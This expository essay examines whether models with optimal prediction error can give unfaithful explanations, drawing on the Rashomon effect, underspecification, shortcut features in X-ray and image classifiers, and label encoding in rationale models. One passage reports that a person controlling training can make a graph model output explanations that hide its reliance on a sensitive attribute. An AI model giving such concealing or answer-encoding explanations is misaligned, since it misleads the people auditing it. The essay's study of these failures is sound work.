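# Low prediction error and faithful explanation: whether an optimal model can give irrelevant reasons

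## Prediction error, explanation and faithfulness

A model's prediction error measures how often, or how badly, its outputs miss the right answer. Many models also come with explanations of their predictions. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the prediction depended on. A model with no prediction error can still give reasons that had nothing to do with its predictions.

*GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which each input is a graph, meaning a set of points (nodes) with lines (edges) between some of them. Most nodes are red or blue, and the task is to say whether the blue ones outnumber the red. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, both without edges. The model has an extractor, which selects a piece of the graph as the explanation, and a predictor, which receives only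 that piece and outputs the answer. Suppose the extractor selects the violet node whenever blue outnumbers red, and the green node otherwise. The predictor answers "yes" on violet and "no" on green.

This model's predictions are always correct, but its explanations give irrelevant reasons. For a graph with nine blue nodes and four red ones, it outputs "yes" and gives the violet node as the reason, although every graph whose answer is "no" also contains a violet node. Neither the violet node nor the green one carries any information about the count. Some part of the model must have compared the red nodes with the blue ones, but the explanation includes neither colour.

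### Prediction error and its floor

The vocabulary for error comes from statistical learning theory, and for classification it runs as follows, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf set it out in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008). Inputs X and labels Y come from a joint probability distribution. A loss function puts a cost on predicting f(X) when the label is Y. The simplest one, the 0–1 loss, is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The true risk of a model f is its expected loss over the whole distribution:

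R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)]

With the 0–1 loss, this is the probability of a mistake. Nobody can compute it exactly in practice, because the distribution is unknown. What one can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss over the n training examples:

R_emp(f) = (1/n) Σ loss(f(X_i), Y_i)

Training error and test error can differ greatly. *Learning theory from first principles* (Bach, 2020) fits polynomials to 20 noisy points from a quadratic curve. The polynomial of degree 2 has a training error of 0.04 and a test error of 0.07. At degree 15, the training error falls to 0.01 and the test error rises above 14,000 because the polynomial fits the noise. Doubts about a model's explanations can arise without this kind of overfitting. The coloured-graph model does not overfit. Its true risk is zero, so no amount of new test data would reveal a mistake.

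Zero is not always within reach. People who sort email into spam and non-spam make slips, so some labels are wrong. Classes can also overlap. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf take the task of predicting gender from height: if 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are male, any fixed guess at that height is wrong at least 40% of the time. Write η(x) for the probability that the label is 1 given the input x. The best possible classifier picks the likelier label at each x, and so errs there with probability min(η(x), 1 − η(x)). The average of that quantity over all inputs is the Bayes risk, the lowest true risk that any predictor can reach:

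R* = E[min(η(X), 1 − η(X))]

If noise gives every input one label 90% of the time and the other label 10% of the time, the lowest achievable error rate, R*, is 0.1, and a classifier that errs on one case in ten is optimal. The excess risk of a classifier f is R(f) − R*. On the same data, a classifier with a 12% error rate has an excess risk of two percentage points. A model is predictively optimal if its excess risk is zero.

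The formula for the true risk R(f) contains the model's outputs, the labels and the loss, but no term for an explanation. Changing a model's explanation therefore leaves its true risk unchanged as long as its outputs stay the same. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, treat error and explanation as summaries of the same function. Error condenses the function into one number, while a set of importance scores condenses it into a short list, often for a single input. Such a summary is easy to produce, but on their account one still has to establish that it is faithful.

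### What counts as an explanation

The most common kind of explanation is a selection of input parts, such as words, pixels or nodes, often with a score for the importance of each. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives the example of a fact-checking claim about the Rodney King riots, where the highlighted words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". An explanation can also be written text, either a short justification of the verdict or a chain of thought, which is the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. Finally, an explanation can consist of named concepts. A concept bottleneck model first computes a layer of concepts that people can read and then predicts from them. For example, a bird classifier might output "red wing" and "hooked beak" before naming the species.

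These explanations differ in when they arise. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, use "post hoc" for methods that take a finished model and extract information from it. One such method deletes a word from the input and records how far the output shifts. Since the model itself stays as it was, so does its error. The alternative is to constrain the model from the start so that it is readable, which can cost some accuracy. Self-explaining models take this route. They have the form

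f(x) = g(e(x))

where the extractor e turns the input x into an explanation e(x), and the predictor g works from that explanation alone.

The explanation e(x) can omit the grounds for the prediction even though g sees nothing else, because e processes the whole input before selecting anything. The design is appealing because it seems to rule this out. In the coloured graphs, e does all the counting, and the single node it outputs does not record it. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned about such designs in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), arguing that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, the weights with which a network combines parts of its input. Some researchers had taken these weights for a built-in explanation, and later work cast doubt on that.

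Written reasoning is even less guaranteed to be faithful. Sun describes chain of thought as two steps, in which the model generates reasoning r from the input x, then generates the answer from x and r. Because x is still available at the second step, the answer need not depend on r. In the "predict-then-explain" arrangement, the answer is fixed before the model writes any justification.

Self-explaining models also need some pressure to keep explanations short, since an extractor could otherwise select the entire input, which is safe for prediction but uninformative. Designers therefore often add a penalty on explanation size to the training objective, and this has made the phrase "optimal true risk" ambiguous. Azzolin and colleagues prove that several graph models can reach it with irrelevant explanations, but for most of those models the quantity being minimised is expected prediction loss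 plus such a penalty. In one of them, SMGNN, every selected node adds λ/|V| to the objective, where |V| is the number of nodes in the graph and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the graph with nine blue nodes, four red, one green and one violet, selecting the violet node adds λ/15, while selecting the thirteen nodes that determine the answer adds 13λ/15. Both explanations can accompany a perfect prediction, so their true risk in the ordinary sense is the same, and only the penalty favours the irrelevant one.

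### Faithful, plausible and true

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because a sensible-looking highlight is a good sign that the answer is correct. But the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers, so neither users' approval nor their improved performance is evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement of explanation quality at all, because a person who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model and would not need one. They think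 a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on one to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

Faithfulness is also different from being right about the world. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) uses a definition from Camburu that separates an accurate description of the model's decision process from a correct argument for the answer. For a lending model that rejects applicants by postcode, the explanation "postcode" is faithful, even though postcode is a bad reason to reject someone. The explanation "income too low for the repayments" is unfaithful if income played no part in the prediction, even if it is true of the applicant.

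Murdoch and colleagues make a closely related distinction between predictive accuracy, which is how well a model approximates the data, and descriptive accuracy, which is how well an interpretation captures the relationships the model has learned. They say the two often conflict, because simple models are easier to describe but sometimes predict worse. The coloured-graph model has perfect predictive accuracy and almost no descriptive accuracy. That conflict doesn't explain the gap, because an extractor that selected all the red and blue nodes would permit equally good predictions.

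None of these definitions is formal. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) quotes Lyu and colleagues, who admit that the field has no consistent formal definition and that people often define faithfulness through whatever metric they happen to use. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a behavioural working definition, under which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The violet-node explanation does badly by this definition. If we recolour six of the nine blue nodes red, an observer who believed the explanation would expect the answer to remain "yes", since the violet node is still in place, but the model now answers "no".

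*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes "explanatory" faithfulness, which requires that the explanation reflect the decision process, from "causal" faithfulness, which also requires that the prediction depend on the reasoning the model generates. The distinction was made for written reasoning, but it can be applied to coloured graphs. There, the predictor's answer depends entirely on the node it receives, which meets the added requirement, even though the explanation does not reflect the decision process. Showing that a prediction depends on its explanation is therefore not enough to show that the explanation describes how the model arrived at the prediction.

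Most practical tests involve changing the input and observing the output. An explanation is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when everything else in the input changes, and necessary if altering the explanation changes the prediction. The recolouring shows that the violet node is not sufficient, though a tester who tried other changes might miss this.

Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to grade faithfulness by degree rather than judge it as yes or no. Every explanation simplifies the model and loses information, so a critic can always find some input on which it misdescribes the model. This is a fair point about explanations that are roughly right, but it doesn't apply to the violet node, which omits every feature that mattered.

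### Two gaps

The features a model uses may differ from those its designers intended, and the features stated in the explanation may differ from those the model uses. These two mismatches are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other.

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and most of the sick patients were X-rayed on a portable machine that prints a marker in the corner of the image. The classifier learns to rely on the marker. Its heat map, which colours the image by importance, highlights the corner but not the lungs. The classifier is a failure, because its designers wanted it to detect disease. But the heat map is a faithful explanation, and a radiologist who glanced at it would know that something was wrong.

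The coloured-graph model fails in the opposite way. It uses the counts of red and blue nodes, as intended, but gives the violet node as its explanation. Azzolin and colleagues make a similar distinction when they compare their graph models with concept bottleneck models. They describe a concept that has acquired an unintended meaning as a case of poor alignment between people and the machine. A self-explaining graph model only has to show which features it relies on, whether those are sensible or spurious, and the violet node does not show this.

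When both gaps occur together, the explanation hides the fault that a reader would want it to reveal. An X-ray classifier could depend on the marker while its heat map highlights the lungs. This can also be deliberate. Azzolin and colleagues show that someone who controls the training of a graph model can make it output chosen explanations that hide its reliance on a sensitive attribute. If the marker predicts pneumonia in that hospital as accurately as the lungs do, three classifiers will have the same error on the hospital's own images: one that uses the lungs, one that uses the marker and shows this in its heat map, and one that uses the marker but highlights the lungs.

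## Why the lowest error does not settle which features a model uses

The equal error of those three classifiers is one instance of a general argument, which has three premises.

1. The true risk depends only on a model's outputs, and only on inputs that the data distribution produces. If f and g give the same output with probability 1, then R(f) = R(g).
2. Different functions can agree on all of those inputs. If a hospital's X-rays have a marker in the corner exactly when the lungs show disease, a classifier that reads the lungs and a classifier that reads the marker never disagree there. They would disagree on an image with healthy lungs and a marker.
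3. Different computations can produce the same function. To decide whether blue nodes outnumber red ones, a program can count each colour and compare the totals. It can also cross off one red and one blue node at a time until a colour runs out. The two programs agree on every possible graph.

Several functions can therefore achieve any given risk, including the Bayes risk, and each function can be computed in several ways. A new test can still distinguish the lung classifier from the marker classifier by erasing the marker from a sick patient's image and checking which classifier's output changes. The two counting programs give the same output for every input, so distinguishing them requires looking inside them.

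Optimality does pin down something. With the 0–1 loss, write f* for the classifier that picks the likelier label at each input. The excess risk of any other classifier f is then

R(f) − R* = E[ |2η(X) − 1| · 1{f(X) ≠ f*(X)} ]

where the last factor is 1 if the two classifiers disagree and 0 if they agree. An optimal classifier must therefore match f* on practically every input that occurs, except where both labels are equally likely. But this is a constraint on outputs. A result that ties the quality of explanations to excess risk, such as a claimed bound on their infidelity, has to bring in some further assumption.

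### Two worked examples

Two invented examples illustrate the argument with numbers, and their arithmetic does not come from a published source. In both, half the patients have pneumonia (Y = 1) and half do not (Y = 0). The feature X1 is 1 if the lungs look cloudy, and it differs from Y in 10% of patients. X2 is 1 if the image has a stamp in the corner. The designers want the model to use X1.

Suppose a technician stamps every cloudy image and no others, so that X2 always equals X1. The stamp adds no information, and the Bayes risk is 10%. A model that outputs X1 reaches this error rate, and so does a model that outputs X2 and ignores the lungs. Of the 16 possible functions of two binary features, four have the lowest error: output X1, output X2, output 1 if both features are 1, and output 1 if either is. These four give different answers only on images where X1 and X2 differ, and this hospital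 has none. If a new technician then stamps images at random, the model that outputs X1 still errs on 10% of patients, but the model that outputs X2 errs on 50%.

Now suppose that a doctor who has examined the patient stamps the image if she suspects pneumonia. She is wrong about 5% of patients, and given the true diagnosis, her mistakes are independent of the errors in X1. The lungs and the stamp are both right for 85.5% of patients (0.9 × 0.95). Only the stamp is right for 9.5%, only the lungs for 4.5%, and neither for 0.5%. When the two disagree, the stamp is right about 68% of the time (0.095 / 0.14), so the best rule is to always follow the stamp, which gives an error of 5%. A model that uses only the lungs has an error of 10%, so no model can reach the lowest error here without using the stamp, the unintended feature.

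| Model's rule | Technician's stamp (copy of X1) | Doctor's stamp | Either hospital, once stamps are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the lungs (X1) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Follow the stamp (X2) | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Answer 1 only if both are 1 | 10% | 7.5% | 30% |

More data would not help in either hospital, because these are true risks, not estimates from a sample. With the technician's stamp, the designers can have the model they want without losing accuracy, but they can't identify it by its error. With the doctor's stamp, they have to give up five percentage points of accuracy to get it.

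The choice of loss also affects which features a model uses. Log loss scores probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, so a model in the doctor's hospital would score better by using both the lungs and the stamp. Its best estimate is about 99% for the shared answer when they agree, and about 68% for the stamp's answer when they disagree. The lungs affect the model's confidence, but its yes-or-no answers still follow the stamp every time.

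### The Rashomon effect

Statisticians knew a version of this problem before deep learning. Breiman (2001) wrote that a class of functions often contains many different descriptions of the data with about the same minimum error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but give very different accounts of what happened.

Breiman's main example is a regression that uses the best five of 30 candidate variables. There are about 140,000 possible subsets, and many of them usually have an error within 1% of the lowest, on either the training data or a test set. He gives three such equations. One uses variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27, another uses 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22, and another uses 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28. Only variable 8 appears in more than one. If an analyst called variables "important" because they were in the equation with the lowest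 error, the choice of variables would be close to accidental.

Other kinds of model behave the same way. Breiman found that deleting a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random starting weights each time, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

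The prediction error of a five-variable equation doesn't show which variables it uses, but anyone can see them by reading the equation. A neural network's features can't be read off its weights in this way, so someone who has only its error and its weights still needs a method of explanation, and then has to ask whether that method is faithful.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, gave the idea a formal definition. Take a class of models F, and let f̂ be the member with the lowest training loss L̂. The Rashomon set contains every model whose training loss is within a tolerance θ of that:

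{ f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }

The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of the whole class. The original definition uses the training loss, but we can use the true risk instead and apply it to the stamps. With no tolerance, 4 of the 16 functions are optimal in the technician's hospital, a ratio of 1/4, and only one is optimal in the doctor's hospital, a ratio of 1/16. If the tolerance rises to five percentage points, the set in the doctor's hospital grows to four functions, including the model that reads the lungs.

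Semenova and her co-authors argue that if the set is large, it is reasonable to expect it to contain models with other virtues, such as simplicity or reliance on features people trust. An easily checked sign of a large set, they suggest, is that many standard algorithms do about equally well on the same data. They also admit that proving such a model exists is hard in general, and that finding the best one directly can be computationally intractable. Ordinary training does not search for it.

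### Underspecified training

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) examined how this multiplicity affects systems trained for real use. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. If the pipeline selects predictors only by their error on such data, which of these it returns is arbitrary and can depend on the random seed, a number that fixes chance elements of training such as the starting weights.

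They distinguish underspecification from what they call a structural failure, where a model with the desired behaviour cannot reach the lowest error at all. The technician's stamp is an example of underspecification, and the doctor's stamp is an example of structural failure. For a real case like the doctor's stamp, they cite a skin-cancer classifier, studied by Winkler and colleagues, that relied strongly on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged to be cancerous, perhaps using information that the photograph did not contain, so an optimal predictor on those images has to use the ink.

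If the conflict is structural, two models from the same pipeline should fail in the same way after a shift, whereas if the pipeline is underspecified, they should fail differently. So D'Amour and colleagues retrained models with small arbitrary changes, checked that their ordinary test scores matched, and then compared them on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour.

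A polygenic risk score predicts a trait from a person's genetic variants. Many variants are nearly copies of one another, so analysts group them into clusters and keep one from each. D'Amour and colleagues used the UK Biobank, a large British health database, to build 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each with a different selection of variants from the clusters. All of the scores performed comparably well on British participants. Their performance varied far more on other participants, and it correlated only very weakly with their performance on the British test set (rank correlation 0.135).

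For images, they trained the same network, ResNet-50, 50 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unfamiliar settings, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points. Even so, pairs of networks gave different answers on an average of 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with about 25% of ImageNet images from the same classes.

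A language experiment tested more directly which features models use. Researchers pretrained BERT, a leading language model of the time, five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out which noun a pronoun refers to, changing only the random seeds. The 100 resulting models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The researchers gave them sentences in which one candidate noun was a profession and the wording was enough to settle the answer. By switching the pronoun's gender, they measured how strongly each model associated each profession with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. Models with nearly identical accuracy therefore relied on gender to quite different degrees.

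This is good evidence that equally accurate models compute different functions, but weaker evidence about which features any one model relies on, because a stress test reveals reliance on a feature only if the test's designers thought of that feature.

### Shortcut features in practice

A shortcut feature predicts the label in the data, but it is not the feature the designers intended the model to use. The usual comparison is with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans had learned to read his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face.

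The best-known machine version also involves horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. They compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector model, an older technique that builds a statistical summary of small image patches. Average precision is higher when a model ranks the true horse images above the rest. The Fisher vector model scored 80.45% on this measure and the network scored 81.60%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

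The team then applied layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes a model's output score backwards and divides it among the pixels. For the network, most of the score went to the horse and rider. For the Fisher vector model, most of it went to a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the benchmark's horse images had a tag like this, and researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing. When the team erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the model classified the car as a horse.

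The edits are stronger evidence than the heat maps, since a heat map might be unfaithful. But they do not show how much of the 80.45% came from the tag, and most horse images had no tag. The team grouped the model's heat maps automatically and found that it also used hurdles and other scenery from riding competitions. The deep network also took a shortcut. For aeroplanes, it relied partly on the plain blue padding that the researchers' software had added at the edges to make the pictures square.

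Chest X-rays are the better case for comparing scores before and after a shift. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York to detect pneumonia, and also tested them on images from Indiana. They report the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

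A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The first figure overstates how well it detects pneumonia. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so a rule that ranked patients by hospital alone reached 0.861. Within a single hospital, where that rule is useless, the network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. A separate network identified the hospital from the X-ray correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sites, helped by the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right.

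Zech and colleagues then varied the imbalance. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, each group with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Training data | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Natural mix of patients | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| Pneumonia rate of 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
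| Pneumonia rate of 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

This is the doctor's stamp example with real data. The imbalance made the hospital a useful clue, which raised the score on images from the training hospitals and lowered it elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, but the gap of more than 0.25 in the last row is too large to be due to chance. Networks trained on one hospital alone did about as well in Indiana as on images from their own hospital.

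During the pandemic, researchers reported systems that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that such systems relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease and failed at new hospitals. These factors included laterality markers, annotations and image borders, according to a later summary in *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*. DeGrave and colleagues blamed the way researchers had gathered the training data, because they thought it was nearly ideal for teaching a model shortcuts. They also warned that testing a model at an outside hospital is not enough to rule out shortcuts.

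Newer medical systems include vision-language models, which take text along with an image, and the text can provide a shortcut. *UniMod* (2026) describes a model that detects glaucoma from photographs of the retina and clinical notes. If the notes contain the words "suspected glaucoma", the model can do well without the photograph, and training does not push it to learn what the disease looks like. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) argues that accuracy on the standard medical benchmarks overstates how far models reason from images. It proposes pairing each training image with a similar-looking one that has a different label, so that ignoring the image increases the model's error.

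Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, audited six sets of multiple-choice medical questions with images for ways to reach the right answer without the intended finding in the image, such as through the wording of the options or writing visible in the picture. They withheld parts of the input and rewrote questions to remove a cue while keeping the medical point and the correct answer. They then assembled 1,000 questions with fewer shortcuts, on which accuracy falls to 5.21% with the text alone and to 12.33% with the answer options alone. Random guessing among four or five options would score higher, so the selection probably left out questions that models had answered correctly without the image. If so, the two figures reflect the selection as much as the models. Wang and colleagues conclude that a claim about image reasoning needs evidence of how the model reached its answer,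 which a benchmark score does not provide. They do not conclude that models never use images, and they make no claim about what happens inside a model.

### Whether validated accuracy is enough

Some people argue that reasons do not matter much as long as the accuracy is real. Breiman advised aiming for predictive accuracy first and then trying to understand why. Some people in medicine go further and hold that a well-tested system needs no reasons at all. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible reasons have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. And if a readable model misses more tumours than an opaque one, choosing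 the readable model harms patients.

People who take this view want more evidence than a single benchmark, including tests on varied data, trials in real clinics and regular audits. They would also let a system do only the task it has passed tests for. They have a good answer to an example their critics often use. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was correct, because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment lowered their risk. The network predicted deaths well under existing practice, but it would be a mistake to use it to decide who needs intensive care, because that is a different task.

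The main reply to the accuracy-first view is that a test measures error only on the distribution it samples. The technician's hospital could test the lung model and the stamp model on a million of its own patients and find an error of about 10% for both. A second hospital where the technician has the same habit would get the same result, which is why DeGrave and colleagues' warning about outside tests is such a problem for that view. Someone has to vary the stamp to show that the model relies on it, and nobody will do that without first suspecting it. In the horse example, a heat map highlighted the corner of the picture where the tag was, and only then did anyone think of erasing the tag. I think this is the best argument for caring about a model's reasons, because it appeals only to accuracy in places where nobody has measured it yet.

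People also use reasons for purposes that a score cannot serve. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that designers should build models that people can read for such decisions, because explaining an opaque model afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practice. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether high-stakes decisions ever need an opaque model. It cites the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with another company's proprietary model, so residents could not check a reading by inspecting its calculation.

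Scientific discovery is another such purpose, since a geneticist who wants to know which variants raise eye pressure learns little from a score alone. But the Rashomon effect weakens the case for demanding reasons here too. A perfectly faithful explanation of one of the 1,000 eye-pressure scores would list the variants in that score, and an equally good score would have a different list. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, notes that the effect prevents modellers from determining which model generated the data. Even a faithful explanation of a model may therefore not describe the biology.

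The accuracy-first side has not said how much testing is enough. Even one hospital's data contain several distributions. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). A model that passed every local test could therefore become less accurate when the hospital moved a scanner.

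The other side has not said what to do about the doctor's stamp. A readable model that uses only the lungs makes 50 more mistakes per 1,000 patients as long as the doctor keeps stamping, and someone has to decide whether protection against a future change is worth the extra mistakes. It is also unclear how often a readable model can match an opaque one. Semenova and colleagues tested decision trees and regressions on 52 public data sets, which differ considerably from X-rays or clinical notes. An audit of a model's stated reasons also depends on how faithful those reasons are. A self-explaining model can give unfaithful reasons through label encoding, where the choice of what to show reveals the answer.

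## Explanations that encode the answer instead of the reason

The coloured-graph model, with its extractor and predictor, follows a design that researchers first developed for text. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) wanted a network to justify each prediction with phrases from its input text. They used about 1.5 million beer reviews, averaging 145 words, whose writers had rated appearance, smell and palate separately. For example, a model that predicts five stars for appearance should also output a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

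### A predictor that receives only the selection

The extractor reads the whole review and marks each word with z_t = 1 (selected) or z_t = 0 (not selected). The predictor receives only the selected words and outputs a rating. The training data contain reviews and ratings, but no examples of good selections. Lei and colleagues trained both parts together to minimise the average of

(predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ Σ z_t + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|

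The squared difference is the prediction loss. The λ₁ term penalizes each selected word, and the λ₂ term penalizes each switch between selected and unselected words, which favours phrases over scattered words.

For appearance, the model selected 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those words were in sentences that people had marked as describing appearance. A model that selected words by attention weight reached 80.6%. According to the survey *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022), the design performed about as well as a model given the full text, and in most cases it used no more than 30% of that text.

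The design also seems to guarantee faithfulness. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls this guarantee "certification of exclusion", meaning that an unselected word cannot contribute to the prediction. Attention doesn't guarantee this, because a word with a low weight can still have a large effect. Jacovi and Goldberg noted in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) that the field accepted highlighted text as a faithful explanation if it was provably the predictor's only input.

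But the guarantee covers only the predictor. The extractor reads the whole review to produce the mask, the list of ones and zeros that blanks out the unselected words. Changing an unselected word may therefore change the mask, which may change the prediction.

### The choice of words as a message

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) shows how an explanation can encode the answer through the position of the selected word. Suppose every text belongs to one of two classes, and the full text always determines which. The extractor selects only the first word of a text in one class and only the last word of a text in the other. The predictor can infer the class from the word's position, so it is always right. If the first class is negative reviews, a negative review that begins with "The" gets "The" as its explanation, even though the word is irrelevant to the review's sentiment.

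The first-word/last-word model is the simplest form of label encoding. Its explanation still meets the usual formal requirements, since it is as short as a non-empty explanation can be and the masked text predicts the label as well as the full text does. A common criterion is to maximise the mutual information between the label and the masked text, which measures how much the masked text reduces uncertainty about the label. The model achieves this maximum because the masked text reveals the mask, which encodes the label.

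An extractor could still encode the answer if the positions of the words were hidden. It could select a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones, as *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* points out. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that selects one word for a positive review and two for a negative one. Comparing the selected words with human annotations might not reveal a code either. An extractor could use the first and last words of the sentence about appearance, and every word it selected would count as correct.

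One review in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* describes a cloudy, yellow beer that looks "like swamp water". A model with the original design selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no" and "no". Another model, whose extractor also received a predicted label, selected a full stop followed by "looks", then "no" and "no". An extractor that already has the predicted label only needs to pass it on, which it can do with almost any words.

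### How much a selection can carry

Counting the possible selections shows how much room there is for a code. The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If the extractor selects one pixel, it has 784 options, so its choice can carry log₂(784), or about 9.6 bits. Naming one of ten digits takes only log₂(10), about 3.3 bits. An extractor that can select up to n of D features has a capacity of

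log₂( C(D,0) + C(D,1) + … + C(D,n) ) bits

where C(D,i) is the number of ways to choose i features out of D.

Shortening an explanation therefore does little to stop label encoding. In a beer review of 145 words, 14% is about 20 words.

| What the extractor may select | Possible selections | Capacity | Needed for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 784 pixels | 784 | 9.6 bits | 3.3 bits (ten digits) |
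| Up to two of 784 pixels | 307,721 | 18.2 bits | 3.3 bits (ten digits) |
| One block of 20 words out of 145 | 126 | 7.0 bits | 1 bit (good or bad) |
| Any 20 words out of 145 | about 2 × 10²⁴ | 81 bits | 1 bit (good or bad) |

### What the training objective rewards

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that a common training objective favours such codes. They studied methods that train a single extractor to explain any input, and train a predictor alongside it. Two well-known examples are L2X, which selects a fixed number of features, and INVASE, which pays a penalty for each one. The objective is to maximise

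E[ log q(y | masked x) − λR(s) ]

where q is the probability that the predictor gives to the true label, s is the selection, and R is a penalty that grows with the number of selected features.

Their Lemma 1 concerns a task with K classes and D features. If the input fully determines the label and K is no larger than D, the best possible extractor selects at most one feature per input.

1. The extractor receives the whole input, so it can work out the class.
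2. There are at least as many features as classes, so each class can have a feature of its own. For digits, one pixel can stand for 0, another for 1, and so on.
3. The predictor checks which feature is visible and gives the corresponding class a probability of 1. The log of that probability is 0, the highest possible value.
4. A model that selects two or more features cannot predict any better, and it pays a larger penalty.

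The feature that stands for a class can be unrelated to it. For the digit images, ten pixels from the blank margin would be enough, one for each digit. Using an empty selection to stand for one of the digits would reduce the number of selected features further.

A model at this optimum has a true risk of zero. The relevant features here are the pixels that form the digit, and, as with the coloured graphs, only the penalty favours the code over a selection of those features.

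Lemma 1 assumes noiseless labels, so the Bayes risk is zero. With noisy labels, the best predictor under log loss outputs the correct probability of each class, so the extractor has to transmit those probabilities instead of a single class. A further lemma by Jethani and colleagues covers the case where the correct probabilities take only N different combinations of values. If J is the smallest number for which C(D,0) + … + C(D,J) is at least N, then some extractor and predictor reproduce all the probabilities exactly while selecting at most J features on average.

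In the hospital where a doctor stamps suspicious X-rays, for example, the four combinations of lungs and stamp correspond to pneumonia probabilities of about 99%, 68%, 32% and 1%. If the extractor selects a different pixel for each combination, the predictor can output the correct probability based on which pixel was selected. The model errs on 5% of patients, which is the Bayes risk, and explains each prediction with one arbitrary pixel. If the probabilities varied continuously, a finite code could only approximate them, but selections of at most one pixel from 784 could still encode the risk of disease in steps of about 0.13 percentage points.

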